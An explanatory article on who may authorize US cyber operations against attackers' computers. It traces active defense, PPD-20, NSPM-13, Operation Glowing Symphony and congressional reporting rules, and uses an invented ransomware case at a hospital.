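# Predelegated authority and active defense in national cyber operations

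## What it means to act against an attacker's computers, and who must say yes

Predelegated authority is permission that a superior gives a subordinate in advance to carry out a defined class of operations without asking each time. When someone attacks a computer network from abroad, it affects who may act against the machines the attack comes from, and governments must consider how much of that choice they can make before an attack happens. Such action is a form of active defense, which covers what a defender does beyond blocking hostile traffic and repairing damage, from placing decoys inside its own network to acting on an attacker's computers.

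Proposals range from requiring White House approval for each operation, to giving US Cyber Command (the military organization that conducts cyber operations) standing permission, to giving victims the right to strike back themselves. Another option is to have courts or commissions examine operations one at a time.

The term "active defense" comes from land warfare. According to *Into the Gray Zone* (2016), a task-force report from George Washington University's Center for Cyber and Homeland Security, General William DePuy of the US Army used it in the 1970s, after studying the 1973 Arab-Israeli War, to describe a mobile defense that wore an attacker down. This defense included counterattacks, but only inside the contested area. That limit is hard to apply on the internet, where the machine doing the damage may be in a stranger's home.

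### How a remote attack reaches its victim

Intruders seldom connect to a victim directly. An intruder typically rents a server from a hosting company, often under a false name, and uses it to issue commands. This control server reaches the victim through relays, which are other people's machines, such as home routers or office computers, that malware has hijacked. A network of hijacked machines under one operator is called a botnet. Each relay accepts a connection from one machine and opens a new one to the next, so the victim's logs record only the last relay's address. To trace the connection further, an investigator needs records or access from that relay, then from the hosting company, and then perhaps from another relay.

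When an attacker uses an innocent owner's computer as a relay, that computer is called a third-party system, and its owner usually doesn't know about the attacker. In the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command told a Senate committee that foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge. Retaliating against the address in the log is therefore likely to hit a third-party system.

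Geography adds a second difficulty because every router and server is in some country's territory. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US Department of Defense's joint doctrine for cyber operations, states that "there is no stateless maneuver space". That edition is the last one open to the public. According to the DefenseScoop report *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023), its successor dates from December 2022 and can be read only by holders of department access cards. The 2018 edition labels cyberspace blue where the United States and its partners protect it, red where an adversary owns or controls it, and gray everywhere else. An adversary controls a machine only if it can direct it to the exclusion of others, so a hidden foothold is not enough, and most hijacked home routers stay gray.

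### The range of active defense

The mildest measures stay within the defender's own network. A honeypot is a decoy server that holds nothing of value. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in, so a login signals an intrusion and may reveal some of the intruder's methods. Defenders can also plant false documents among their files, or hunt through their own systems for intruders who have already got past the firewall. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security says hunting offers high value at low risk, and finds it surprisingly uncommon.

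Blocking traffic is a borderline case of active defense. A hospital that refuses traffic at its own firewall is practicing passive defense, but Herpig (2021), in *Active Cyber Defense Operations*, a policy paper for a German think tank, counts government orders that make internet providers block or reroute traffic for everybody as active defense. He excludes firewalls, as well as decoys that only gather intelligence, and restricts the term to measures that a state carries out or mandates. The wider usage, which includes blocking orders, is more helpful for questions about permission because it covers the point at which a defender first needs someone else's.

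Tracking beacons are small pieces of code hidden in a file. One kind raises an alarm if an unauthorized user tries to take the file out of its home network. The more aggressive kind travels with the stolen file and reports the addresses and configuration of the computers it passes through. This second kind runs code on machines the defender does not own, though it breaks nothing there.

Taking over a control server goes further. Infected computers regularly contact this server for instructions, usually at an internet address or domain name written into the malware. If the authorities seize the server, or get the domain name to point to their own machine, the infected computers connect to them instead and stop receiving the criminal's orders. Technicians call this a sinkhole. The malware remains on the computers but sits idle, and the owners may never learn of it.

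Deleting the malware means changing those owners' computers. In the operation against the Emotet botnet, which Europol announced in January 2021, police from several countries took control of the criminals' infrastructure and used it to quarantine the malware on infected machines around the world. They also changed the malware's settings so that it contacted a server set up to collect evidence. Herpig points out that nobody should assume that the owners consent to such a cleanup, even if most probably would.

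In the most aggressive forms of active defense, defenders break into an adversary's systems to recover stolen files, or to damage or wipe what they find. The Center for Cyber and Homeland Security advises against recovery missions, even with government partners, because a competent thief will already have copied the files elsewhere. Unlike milder measures, destruction cannot be undone. Herpig treats reversibility as a way to limit the damage if an operation has unintended consequences.

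Dark Reading's *Obama Secret Order Authorizes Cybersecurity Strikebacks* quotes a senior Obama administration official as saying, "Network defense is what you're doing inside your own networks". The official classed anything outside those networks as a cyber operation, even if its purpose was defensive. The Department of Defense also considers consent, defining "response actions" as defensive steps taken outside the defended network without permission from the affected system's owner. Cyber Command's "hunt forward" missions are therefore not response actions, although they take place abroad, because its teams search a foreign government's networks at that government's invitation. Rudd reports more than two dozen of these missions in 2025.

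Cloud computing somewhat blurs the border between a company's own network and outside systems, since the company's most sensitive data may sit on a supplier's machines. A private victim that crosses this border without the state's authority is hacking back, which carries considerable legal risk in the United States.

### Spying and effects operations

A government acting outside its own network can collect information from other systems or interfere with them. The most recent official American definitions of the two kinds of operation come from the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the August memorandum in which President Trump allowed vetted companies to take part in operations against foreign criminal groups. In a cyber surveillance operation, the operator enters a system without authorization, mainly to collect information, and intends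 to remain undetected. In a cyber effects operation, the operator manipulates, disrupts, denies, degrades or destroys systems, the data on them or the physical equipment they control.

Surveillance and effects operations both begin with a break-in but differ in purpose and result. The White House counts the minor manipulation or brief disruption needed to get in as surveillance, as long as nobody intends physical effects or a loss of usability. The military calls spying "exploitation", a term that also covers gaining access and positioning tools for a later attack. Reading the contents of a criminal's control server is therefore surveillance, while cutting the server's link to the infected machines is an effects operation. The same access may serve for both.

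Any government that both spies on attackers' computers and disrupts them has a standing conflict of interest. Targets tend to notice an effects operation because a computer stops working, and the Department of Defense warns that using a tool may expose how it works and spoil it for future missions. An agency that has secretly read a gang's messages for a year has reason to object when another agency proposes to wipe the server.

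*JP 3-12* also defines effects in measurable grades. Degrading a target means reducing its function by a stated percentage. Disrupting it means stopping it completely for a time, normally with a start and end that the planner specifies, while destroying it means damaging it completely and irreparably. Manipulating it makes it do the wrong thing while it appears to work normally. A superior can therefore authorize four hours of disruption in advance and forbid destruction, in terms that operators already use.

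### The institutions

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) traces Cyber Command to a 2009 order by then Secretary of Defense Robert Gates. The command began as a subordinate of Strategic Command and later became a separate combatant command. It defends the Department of Defense's networks (also called the Department of War since September 2025), supports military commanders elsewhere and defends the country against cyberattack. Its Cyber National Mission Force contains the teams that normally carry out response actions abroad.

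Under the 2018 doctrine, however, the military has standing orders to protect only its own networks, so Cyber Command does not defend a civilian hospital by default. The military prepares to defend other networks, including privately owned critical infrastructure, and does so when someone with the authority orders it.

One officer leads both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA collects foreign intelligence, much of it by intercepting communications, and oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems. Rudd, who holds both posts, argues that the arrangement lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". It also means that one person can settle the conflict between reading a server and disabling it. According to Rudd's predecessor, General Timothy Haugh, a 2022 study for the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence found that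 separate leaders would cost more and achieve less. The Congressional Research Service lists whether to separate the posts among the questions that Congress might still reopen, with an independent study.

The Justice Department acts against the same machines under criminal law. Its investigators in the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) act on warrants, whereas the military acts on orders. A 2016 change to Rule 41 of the federal rules of criminal procedure let the FBI ask a judge for a warrant to search and alter computers remotely. In 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to remove web shells, small programs that let an intruder return at will, from privately owned servers in the United States. Cyber Command and the NSA also help the FBI and the Treasury disrupt ransomware gangs.

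### Permission in advance and permission each time

A predelegation specifies at least who holds the authority, which operations it covers, how long it lasts and what it excludes. Standing authority is predelegated authority that stays in force until it expires or someone withdraws it. The clearest example is the defense of the military's own networks, where personnel who detect an intrusion can counter it immediately, without asking Washington, because their commander has already delegated the authority. In its 2018 doctrine, the Department of Defense justified this standing authority on the grounds that the need for it is constant. It required separate authority for each mission in foreign networks because those missions are episodic.

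Predelegated authority is not always open-ended. The main American directive on military cyber operations, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 of 2018, remains classified, but the Congressional Research Service reports that a Joint Staff official described it as delegating authority to the Secretary of Defense to conduct effects operations "for a particular mission". By that description, the authority can end with the mission.

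One-off approval, which requires a new decision for each operation, can coexist with delegation. Under the 2026 memorandum, one director at Justice and one at Homeland Security hold delegated power to approve operations by companies in the program, so neither has to ask the president. They may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Before each operation, a company must still wait for the directors to review its proposal and approve it in writing. To understand a claim that a government has "delegated" cyber operations, readers therefore also need to know how far down the delegation goes.

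Self-defense is different because the attack itself justifies the response, and no superior has to assign a mission. A network owner can unplug an infected machine without anyone's permission. The Department of Defense distinguishes "authorized self-defense" from other action outside the defended network, for which it calls attribution (establishing who is responsible for an attack) crucial. The word "authorized" suggests that even in self-defense, soldiers act within rules written beforehand.

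### An invented case: the hospital at 3 a.m.

In this invented case, ransomware begins to spread through a hospital in the United States at 3 a.m. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can sell back the key. The operators work through a rented server in the Netherlands and a botnet of 2,000 hijacked home routers in 30 countries, including the United States. The hospital's logs contain only household internet addresses. A security company that has been watching the botnet supplies the Dutch server's address, but nobody knows who rents the server.

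Even the colors are not a firm guide, because different schemes can classify the same server differently. A military planner might mark the server red because only the attacker controls it. Herpig classifies machines by the country they are in and adds green for allied territory, so he would mark the server green and give the routers several different colors. The server may also be a virtual one that shares a physical computer with other customers' websites.

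Somebody has to settle the following before anyone touches a machine outside the hospital:

- **The hospital's own network.** Staff can disconnect it without outside permission, but clinicians may lose systems that patients depend on.
- **The aim.** Stopping the encryption, recovering the key, preserving evidence and disabling the botnet for the sake of other victims can conflict. Wiping the server might destroy the only copy of the key. If the ransomware no longer needs instructions, taking the server offline will not save a single file.
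- **The target.** The Dutch server is one machine with a paying tenant, while the routers are 2,000 machines with innocent owners.
- **Consent.** The hosting company or the Dutch police could switch the server off lawfully, if they answer in time and the attacker does not notice the inquiry.
- **The effect.** Operators could watch the server, isolate it, take it over or erase it, and only some of those steps are reversible.
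- **Certainty.** Someone must decide how sure is sure enough that this is the control server, that no foreign state stands behind it and that no friendly agency is already inside it.
- **The actor.** The FBI would need a legal basis that reaches a computer abroad and Cyber Command would need an order. A company in the 2026 program would need written approval.
- **The yes.** An official has to give it now, or has to have given it already, in terms that fit this case.
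- **The stop.** Someone must have the power to halt the operation if it spreads beyond its target, and the duty to tell the owners of any machines it has changed.

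## The case for White House approval of each operation

A cyber operation often harms the work of agencies other than the one that carries it out. If Cyber Command wipes a server in Germany, the CIA may lose a source, the FBI may lose the goodwill of the German police, and the State Department has to respond to the German government's complaint. Cyber Command itself suffers few of these losses. Supporters of central control therefore want the decision to rest with the president, who oversees all these agencies, or with the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates them.

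### What other departments stand to lose

A 2008 dispute shows how an operation can destroy an intelligence source. According to Nextgov's *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010), which carried a Washington Post report, the CIA and the Saudi government had set up a website to uncover terrorist plots in the kingdom. By early 2008, senior American military officials were convinced that extremists were using it to plan attacks on US troops in Iraq. The Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated* reports that the CIA valued the site for its intelligence, while the military, led by the NSA, thought it endangered soldiers. The military won the dispute, and instead of asking the Saudis to switch the site off, the government attacked the servers that hosted it, reportedly disrupting more than 300 other servers in Saudi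 Arabia, Germany and Texas.

According to Gizmodo, however, a task force of officials met before the attack and went ahead despite the CIA's objections. Consultation alone did not save the source, and a president who sided with the military would have made the same choice. Central review can add a decision-maker who belongs to neither agency.

Even an operation that causes no accidental damage can harm diplomatic relations. In CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* (2022), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy on President Obama's NSC staff, says states agree on how high a plane must fly to respect another country's sovereignty but have no such agreement about computer intrusions. He says in CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* (2022) that every other country can claim the right to do whatever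 the United States does. In the same article, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says allies worry that Cyber Command could provoke an adversary from inside the allies' networks and draw them into the conflict.

Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's top cyber official, told CyberScoop that an advantage of central control is that the White House can combine a cyber operation with economic and diplomatic measures in one plan. He accepts that some attacks require an immediate response, but says governments can also plan ahead to some extent.

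### Presidential Policy Directive 20

Obama wrote much of this reasoning into Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which he signed in mid-October 2012 to replace a 2004 directive. The White House's *Fact Sheet on Presidential Policy Directive 20* (2013) acknowledged the directive but disclosed little of it. According to *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*, by the privacy group EPIC, former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked the classified text, and the Guardian published it on June 7, 2013.

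The White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy* sorts operations by consent and purpose. Network defense is work on a computer with its owner's consent, while cyber collection is covert spying without it. Defensive cyber effects operations interfere with systems outside the US government's networks to protect national interests from a threat or attack. The mildest of these, "nonintrusive defensive countermeasures", involve no unauthorized access and cause only the minimum effects needed. All other effects operations count as offensive. Taking down the Dutch server in the hospital case would therefore be defensive if the aim was to stop the ransomware, but offensive if the aim was to punish a government that sheltered the gang.

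PPD-20 required President Obama's approval for some operations but not all. Operations, including spying, needed it if they were reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which the White House defined as loss of life, significant action against the United States in response, significant damage to property, serious harm to foreign policy or serious economic impact. Operations with effects inside the United States also needed his approval, except in emergencies. Agencies also had to obtain consent from any country where they expected effects, unless the operation was a military action the president had approved, was in self-defense, or he had waived the requirement.

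Under these rules, the head of the department that wanted to act judged whether significant consequences were likely, so an optimistic secretary could keep a case from the president. But "serious adverse U.S. foreign policy consequences" could describe many operations on an ally's servers, and the consent rule would cover others.

A working group of NSC staff and departments handled policy questions first. If its members disagreed, a question could go to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, and then to the Principals Committee, made up of cabinet members. The White House told these groups to weigh the benefits of an operation against the risks of losing intelligence, provoking retaliation, destabilizing the internet and setting a precedent for other states. They also had to consider who owned the affected machines and whether to notify the owners.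 Obama wanted each decision to be broad enough to guide later proposals with the same risks.

The directive also contained a limited form of predelegated authority. Under its clause on "Emergency Cyber Actions", the secretary of defense could conduct a defensive effects operation when there was no time to reach the president. Other department heads with suitable legal powers could do the same, under procedures that the president had approved. The official had to determine that:

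- the United States was acting in self-defense to prevent imminent loss of life, or damage with lasting national impact to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or military missions
- network defense and law enforcement could not do the job in time, and no previously approved measure would suit better
- significant consequences were unlikely, and the action was nonlethal in intent and limited to what the threat required
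- the action complied with US law and, where practicable, other agencies had coordinated on it

The agencies named for coordination were the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury and Energy, together with the FBI, CIA, NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Whoever acted had to report to the president as soon as feasible.

Even in an emergency, an official could not use this clause for an operation likely to have significant consequences. In the hospital case, the defense secretary might have used it to disable the Dutch server if patients were about to die and the Dutch police could not act in time. To change the hijacked routers inside the United States, he would have had to meet further conditions for domestic operations. The clause would probably not have covered a theft of patient records.

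Obama also ordered agencies to submit for his approval criteria for responding to persistent malicious activity that fell short of an emergency. Under this form of central control, the president set the limits in advance and decided cases outside them himself.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented test of this system is Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command's 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's online media. Martelle (2018) traces it in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, using files that the news site Motherboard and the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, obtained under freedom of information law. In May 2016 Cyber Command ordered the creation of Joint Task Force Ares to attack the group's networks and devices. The orders put no geographic limit on the task force, but creating it did not authorize any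 particular attack.

The plan was technically simple. According to Nakashima (2017), in *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, operators obtained the passwords of Islamic State administrators, logged in, changed the passwords and deleted material such as battlefield video. The difficulty was the location of the accounts, since the Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria, including some American allies, where hosting companies might hold the material.

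CIA Director John Brennan, Secretary of State John Kerry, FBI Director James Comey and Director of National Intelligence James Clapper argued in the White House Situation Room that Washington had to notify those countries, especially allies. Defense Secretary Ash Carter, Cyber Command's Admiral Michael Rogers and General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that existing authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet did not require notice. They expected no harmful side effects and feared that a leak would warn the target and expose American methods. Germany was the most difficult case because Snowden's disclosures had already caused a dispute over the NSA's interception of Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. One former official asked Nakashima how Americans would react if an ally did the same to servers in the United States without warning.

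Besides notification, intelligence collection was also an issue. In *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, Volz (2020) cites former officials who said that taking down Islamic State propaganda could spoil allied efforts to watch the group quietly. One called it "a classic debate of collect vs destroy" and said the agencies were arguing about the operation's scope, not whether to conduct it.

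U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* describes how the approval worked, though much of its text is redacted. Cyber Command sent its plan to other agencies and briefed the Pentagon's policy office and the State Department by video. A targeting board confirmed that the Islamic State was a valid military target, and the package went to the Justice Department. Each mission needed a legal review, a political-military assessment and an estimate of the intelligence the United States would gain or lose. Other agencies then formally objected, or "non-concurred". Rogers could not settle every objection with the agencies' leaders, so he took the rest to Carter, as the rules required. The Deputies and Principals Committees met several times, Cyber Command adjusted its plan, and Carter approved the result.

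In the files, Cyber Command's concept of operations is dated September 12, and the authorization came on November 8, eight weeks later. Nakashima's sources said the launch should have happened at the end of September, which suggests a delay of about six weeks, though Volz could not establish its exact length. Washington eventually notified about 15 countries, and Cyber Command acted in only five or six.

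U.S. Cyber Command's assessment of the delay was mixed. The command complained that the time spent resolving objections had "prevented" it from carrying out some part of the plan, now redacted, as originally designed. In the same assessment, it reported that the agencies had resolved their objections in a way that preserved the operation's timing and tempo, and it advised testing the new procedures in future operations "before considering further delegation of authority". By the time of its *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, the command judged that coordination with other agencies was working well.

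The operation's benefits, which had to outweigh the diplomatic harm, are also disputed. Cyber Command claimed that the Islamic State lost time and resources because of it. Nakashima reports that about a month into the campaign, intelligence officers concluded that the group was restoring the content or moving it to new servers. Martelle points to research showing that English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly from November 2016 and did not recover. However, that activity had been declining since February, and coalition forces were also attacking the group on the ground. Evan Kohlmann of the research firm Flashpoint saw propaganda releases drop from mid-October, before the operation began, and noted that the group had lost many of its media staff in the fighting.

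### Did the process stop nearly everything?

The main objection to central control is that it prevented almost all operations. In an article that SD Québec (2020) reposted from the trade publication C4ISRNET, one official said he could count Cyber Command's operations over roughly a decade on "less than two fingers", and a member of Congress said that the Pentagon had conducted no offensive cyber operation in five years. John Bolton, who became President Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote that he found the interagency process "frozen solid".

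Ryan Duff, a former Cyber Command tactician, told Motherboard that he never saw a plan go forward without intense scrutiny from the entire government. CyberScoop's *Top Secret documents show Cyber Command's growing pains* (2020) cites a 2017 essay in which Carter blamed the intelligence agencies, writing that they tended to delay or block useful tools to protect their own collection. General Stephen Townsend, who led the coalition against the Islamic State, described a successful operation that used cyber tools to find and destroy the group's command posts. According to The Defense Post's *US cyber war against ISIS faced bureaucratic hurdles, newly declassified documents reveal*, he thought that an operation that slow would not work against Russia or China.

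This evidence shows that operations were rare and approval was laborious, but it is weaker evidence that White House review was the reason. Carter also wrote that Cyber Command "never really produced any effective cyber weapons or techniques" against the Islamic State, which no approval process could explain. An April 2016 briefing in Martelle's collection still gave only a very general concept of the mission, more than a year after the order to provide cyber support for the war. That lag was much longer than the six-week delay that autumn. Cyber Command also reported that the procedure for taking objections to the defense secretary had been used only once, for Glowing Symphony.

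No public count of rejected proposals exists. One would help, but it would miss the plans that officers never submitted because they expected objections. Cyber Command's 30-day assessment recommended settling objections faster, which a president can arrange without giving up the decision. Trump went further in 2018 with NSPM-13, a memorandum that replaced PPD-20 and let the Pentagon act with less outside review. According to Volz, frustration over Glowing Symphony helped motivate the change.

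### The 2022 review

The Biden administration reopened the question in early 2022. The State Department and other agencies objected that NSPM-13 put military priorities above civilian ones and neglected the effects of operations on diplomacy, human rights and private companies' infrastructure. Their sharpest complaint was that the Pentagon could override the State Department's objection without explaining why and without the White House knowing, according to a Washington Post report cited in Lin (2022), *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*.

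The State Department mainly wanted more say over "third-party notifications", or whether to tell a country before acting against an adversary's server on its territory. The same issue had divided Obama's cabinet in 2016. Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's general counsel, told CyberScoop that he did not object to notification itself but was concerned that case-by-case decisions by the NSC would defeat the purpose of delegation. CyberScoop also reported that Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, who led a congressional commission on cyber policy, warned Biden in April that weakening NSPM-13 would make American deterrence less credible.

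By November the Pentagon had largely won, keeping the main parts of its delegated power, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* (2022). Cyber Command's quick work against Russian operations in Ukraine had helped its case. In return, the White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance, and agencies could challenge an operation through a "documented dispute resolution process". The revised memorandum had gone to Biden for review, but the article did not report that he had signed it. This account comes from anonymous officials describing a classified text.

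These terms answer the objection about hidden disagreements without restoring approval for each operation. Lin thinks presidential approval makes little sense for the vast majority of operations and would reserve it for those that could have strategic effects, such as any that might affect an adversary's nuclear command and control. Daniel proposes a sliding scale, with more senior officials reviewing an operation as its diplomatic risk, damage or chance of setting a precedent rises. Either approach requires someone to estimate the risk before the president hears of the operation. Under PPD-20, the head of the department that wanted to carry out the operation made that estimate.

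## The case for standing authority at Cyber Command

Supporters of standing authority for Cyber Command argue that hostile states enter American networks every day, so the military must work against those states every day too, and a cabinet committee cannot keep up. White House review suits a government that conducts cyber operations rarely and treats each one as a foreign policy decision.

### Why deterrence fails in constant contact

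Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, set out the theory behind this position in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, usually by threatening punishment. Deterrence made sense for nuclear weapons because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and the threatened punishment is terrible enough to prevent one.

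Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that computer networks lack the conditions that deterrence needs. Armies normally stay behind borders, so contact between them is occasional, and a government can forbid others to cross. On the internet, every state's operators can reach every other state's computers at any time. New software flaws keep appearing, so a state that holds back loses ground to one that keeps looking for them. They call this condition constant contact.

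Most intrusions also fall well below the level of an armed attack. If a foreign intelligence service copies one set of engineering drawings from a defense contractor, no president will shut down a power grid in return, and the foreign service knows it. Yet a thousand such thefts may change the balance of power between two countries. Fischerkeller and Harknett conclude that the victim should contest small intrusions continuously instead of waiting for an attack serious enough to punish. They still expect deterrence to work against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack.

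This theory alone does not justify delegation. Constant contact is a reason to conduct more operations than a president can personally approve, but NSC staff or a committee that met every day could approve them. To justify leaving the decision to the Pentagon, supporters also need to show that opportunities disappear quickly. Some do, since a gang can move to a new server within hours, and an administrator who patches a flaw may lock out an operator who was about to use it. But building secret access to a foreign network can take months, which gives reviewers plenty of time to examine the target and the plan. Speed is therefore a better argument for delegating the final decision to act than for delegating that earlier review.

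Cyber Command adopted much of the theory in its 2018 vision, *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, and its doctrine became known as persistent engagement. The command proposed to operate continuously and as close as possible to the origin of hostile activity, so that adversaries would have to spend more on defense and would have less capacity to attack. It asked for policies and decision-making procedures that would let it act quickly. It also expected adversaries to accuse the United States of militarizing cyberspace, which it listed as a diplomatic risk.

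The Pentagon's September 2018 cyber strategy said the military would "defend forward" to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. "Defend forward" describes where the military acts, and "persistent engagement" describes how often, so a president could adopt both and still require presidential approval for every operation.

The Pentagon kept defend forward in its 2023 strategy but claimed less for it. It wrote that cyber capabilities have little deterrent effect if the military holds them in reserve or uses them in isolation. The point about holding them in reserve supports Fischerkeller and Harknett, while the point about isolation is close to Christopher Painter's case for planning cyber operations centrally, alongside diplomacy and economic pressure.

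### What is publicly known about NSPM-13

Trump signed NSPM-13 in August 2018. Only its title, *United States Cyber Operations Policy*, is public, so outsiders have to infer its contents from officials' remarks, anonymous sources and the reporting rules Congress wrote afterwards.

The evidence is strongest that the secretary of defense receives the authority. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. By this description, NSPM-13 is a procedure for making delegations, each with its own limits. The Joint Staff official who spoke of authority "for a particular mission" described it in much the same way.

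PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, a summary for government contractors, describes the memorandum as letting the Pentagon and Cyber Command start operations without prior White House approval. If Ney is right, they can do this only after the president has delegated the mission.

It is less clear how much authority the secretary passes on to Cyber Command's commander. The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), describes NSPM-13 as delegating the secretary's powers under Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, to make Cyber Command more agile. According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress has told the Pentagon to assess in its periodic reviews of cyber policy whether the commander needs "further delegation". The word "further"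 suggests the commander already holds some delegated authority, but neither source shows which decisions he can make alone.

Nakashima, citing anonymous sources, wrote in *White House authorizes 'offensive cyber operations' to deter foreign adversaries* (2018) that the military could act without a lengthy approval process if an operation stayed below the use of force and would not cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. She does not mention two of PPD-20's tests, likely retaliation and serious harm to foreign policy. If her account is complete, Trump removed the tests most likely to send an operation on an ally's server to the White House for approval.

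Nobody outside the government can check whether officials follow the dispute process that other agencies reportedly won in the 2022 review.

In December 2019, Congress required the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 15 days when the president delegates authority for military cyber operations. The secretary must also notify them within 15 days of approving a concept of operations under such a delegation, describe its objectives, and list the countries where forces may use the authority. These requirements suggest that the president delegates a mission, the secretary approves a plan for it, and the plan has geographic limits.

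In the hospital case, the outcome could depend on paperwork completed months earlier. Cyber Command might be able to disable the Dutch server that night if the president had delegated authority against that ransomware group and the secretary's plan listed the Netherlands. Someone would have to amend the plan first if it left the Netherlands out.

### What Congress has permitted

A president can delegate military cyber operations more easily if the law treats them as ordinary military work. Congress moved in that direction with the defense authorization act for 2019, which Trump signed in August 2018, the same month as NSPM-13.

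Section 1632 of the act rewrote a 2015 law that is now section 394 of Title 10. The 2015 version directed the secretary to conduct cyber operations, when properly authorized, "in response" to malicious activity by a foreign power. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, covers operations "to defend the United States and its allies, including in response" to such activity. Response is now only one permitted purpose, so the military does not have to wait for an attack. Congress also affirmed that the military may conduct these operations short of hostilities and in places where no hostilities are taking place, for purposes that include deterrence and preparing for later operations.

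The section's treatment of secrecy matters even more for delegation, because a covert action needs a written finding signed by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that the law defines covert action as activity to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. Many cyber operations fit that definition because their operators conceal who they are. The law exempts "traditional military activities", but it was debatable whether breaking into a server outside a war zone was traditional.

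In section 1632, Congress settled the argument by declaring that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity if the president or the secretary has authorized it and it serves one of several purposes, such as defending against malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States. The secretary can therefore approve such an operation without a presidential finding. Congress added that the section does not itself authorize any specific operation. The section removed a legal obstacle to delegation but left the decision to the president.

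Section 1642 of the same act comes closer to predelegated authority. It applies when the "National Command Authority" (the president and the secretary of defense) determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyberattacks against the American government or people, including attempts to influence elections. The National Command Authority may then authorize the secretary, acting through Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional" action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. A single determination about a campaign can thus support many operations against it.

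In 2022 Congress passed a broader version that covers campaigns by any foreign power against the government or critical infrastructure and requires the president to make the determination. Neither provision was written for ordinary criminals. When Congress wanted Cyber Command's help against Mexican trafficking organizations in 2023, it passed a separate provision that calls for coordination with other departments and, "as appropriate", consultation with the Mexican government.

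In exchange for this freedom, the secretary owes reports to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees of both chambers:

| Rule | What the secretary must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Section 394 | Military cyber operations, including clandestine ones | Briefing every quarter |
| Section 395 | Each "sensitive" military cyber operation | 48 hours after the operation |
| Section 396 | Use of an approved cyber capability as a weapon | 48 hours after use |
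| Section 396 | Combined results of legal reviews of cyber weapons | Every quarter |
| 2019 notice rule | Delegations by the president and plans the secretary approves under them | 15 days after each |

These rules let the committees supervise a pattern of operations, but they give them no chance to stop one that is about to start.

An operation counts as sensitive if it meets two conditions. First, the military must intend it to cause a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including its proxy forces, with which the United States is not in acknowledged hostilities. Second, either the estimated risk of unintended damage, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, or unwanted detection must be medium or high, or the secretary must decide that the operation deserves notice. The Pentagon makes these estimates, much as it did for Operation Glowing Symphony,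 so an optimistic planner can avoid the 48-hour notice.

The definition also omits ransomware gangs with no connection to a state or a terrorist organization, so Congress might learn of a takedown of the Dutch server only through the quarterly briefing. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change oversight of operations that prepare a network for a later attack. Congress has since rewritten the definition, but it still requires an intended cyber effect, and an operator who only plants hidden access may not intend one yet.

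### The 2018 midterm elections and the hunt-forward missions

The first well-known operation of the new period was on November 6, 2018, the day of the midterm elections. Nakashima reported in *U.S. Cyber Command operation disrupted Internet access of Russian troll factory...* (2019) that Cyber Command blocked internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that had run fake American social media accounts during the 2016 campaign. The disruption lasted about a day, while officials counted the votes. Operators had also messaged Russian operatives directly to tell them that the United States had identified them.

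Supporters regard this as proof that delegation works. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who led the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, said it was no coincidence that the election went ahead without successful Russian interference. Thomas Rid, a historian of information operations, compared the attack to a pinprick that would annoy the Russians more than deter them. Both could be right, because the operation's immediate purpose was to keep the company offline for a short, critical period, which it could do without changing Russia's behavior.

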